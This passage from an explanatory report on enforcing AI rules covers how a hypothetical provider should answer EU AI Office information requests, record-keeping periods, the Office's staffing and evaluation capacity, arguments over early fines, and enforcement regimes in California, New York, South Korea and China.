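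| What access did outside evaluators have? | Contract, access logs, full report | Alder writes "full access", although the least-protected version was available for only one week |
| How much misuse do you detect? | Results of the conversations that staff planted | Alder quotes the first monitor's 90%, although only 81% of cases reach an investigator |
| Who could steal the parameters? | Register of devices, list of people with access | The register omits a backup copy |
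| What did you train on? | Data register, crawler logs, saved opt-outs | Alder copies an old public summary that no longer matches the data |

Several of these answers contain a true figure. That is no defence if the answer is incomplete or misleading, because Article 101 covers both.

The person who knows the subject should draft each answer, and someone else should trace every number back to a record. Alder should then compare the reply with its Model Report, its public summary and anything it has published in California. If the figures differ for a good reason, such as a later test, the reply should give that reason. If a record is missing, Alder should say so and explain why. If it instead wrote a new document and backdated it, it would be making a false statement.

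Alder should also stop deleting relevant data as soon as the request arrives. Article 75a lets the Office order a company to keep data about an AI system. Articles 91 to 93 give it no equivalent power for models, but a company that deletes its logs a week after a request will find it hard to prove that it acted in good faith.

Alder may ask for more time, but only before the deadline and with reasons. Under the implementing regulation, documents need a qualified electronic signature. Alder should obtain one in advance because it requires an identity check. A file that the Commission cannot open counts as not received.

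### How long to keep records

| Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Model documentation and safety records under the Code | 10 years after release |
| Technical file and declaration for a high-risk system | 10 years after it goes on sale |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | 6 months |
| Unredacted version of a framework published under SB 53 | 5 years |

The Commission has five years from the day the breach ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, which may not be enough for a model that stays on the market.

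Suppose Alder releases its model in January 2027 with inadequate security and does not fix this until January 2033. The Commission could fine Alder until January 2038, or until January 2043 if it keeps restarting the limitation period. Under the Code, Alder could destroy its records in January 2037, but it would then be unable to use them in its defence. Keeping them for ten years after the model leaves the market would be safer.

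Six months is a very short time to keep the hiring tool's logs, because a rejected applicant may take longer than that to bring a discrimination claim. Birch should set a longer period that data protection law allows.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official gave Soares a figure of 38 for the safety team, with another 34 people in the compliance team and 145 in the whole Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

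A rough calculation gives an idea of what 36 people can do. They could form nine teams of four. If each team works 220 days a year, and testing one model for the four compulsory risks takes 80 team-days, the unit could test:

9 × 220 / 80 ≈ 25 models a year

That would cover the 20 or so new models that ten providers might release if the staff did nothing else, but they also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and assess replies to requests. If they spent a quarter of their time on testing, they could evaluate about six models a year. The Office therefore has to choose which models to evaluate, and its power to order new safeguards depends on those few evaluations.

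The AI Office has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members to run evaluations. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September.

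Tips from outside can also save the Office a lot of searching. Of its three reporting channels, the whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for safety. The public complaint tool covers only AI systems that the Office supervises, such as Alder's chatbot, but people who work with a provider can use the whistleblower channel to report problems with a model too. An engineer at Alder would know if the company had left bad test results out of its report, while Birch and the public would have no way to find out.

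### Should the Commission use its powers early?

Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a disaster. If companies see that nobody checks their reports, the careful ones will wonder why they spend money on testing that their competitors skip.

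In November, another open letter, described by Uuk, called on EU leaders to support every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. It also called for more capacity to verify what companies report, such as their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

The US government's objection is mainly political. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen that dispute.

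The August requests also went to companies in Europe and Asia, which weakens the charge that the EU is singling out American companies. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen has mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. If only two companies face proceedings, the Commission should explain why.

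Industry's better argument is that the law is uncertain. It does not define which risks are acceptable or how much testing is enough, and companies have had little time to learn what the Office expects. A court could overturn a large fine based on a disputed reading of the research exemption, which would weaken the Office more than waiting would.

This is a good reason to be careful with fines, but not to delay requests and evaluations, which will show the Office and the companies what counts as enough. The first fines should punish clear breaches, such as ignoring a request or refusing to publish a training-data summary. Cases about whether a safeguard was good enough can follow once the Office has tested several models and can show what other providers achieved.

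### Enforcement outside the EU

| Law | Who enforces it | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Orders to correct or stop; fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
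| China, Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The publicity and the risk of further violations probably matter more to these companies than the money.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking abilities with long-range autonomy. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the group could not sue OpenAI under it. The law does not appear to have led to a public penalty so far. Virkkunen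 said in November that several US states were investigating the recent AI incidents, but she did not name the states or the laws.

South Korea has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in January 2027. Even after that, the ministry can fine a company for poor risk management only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem. The fines are too small to trouble a large developer, so the order to stop is the greater threat.

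China relies on controlling access to its market. Officials can refuse a service's filing before launch, and during an inspection the provider must explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked. The agency reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. Losing the Chinese market can cost a company far more than a fine, but officials publish little reasoning when they reject a service, so developers have little to learn from.
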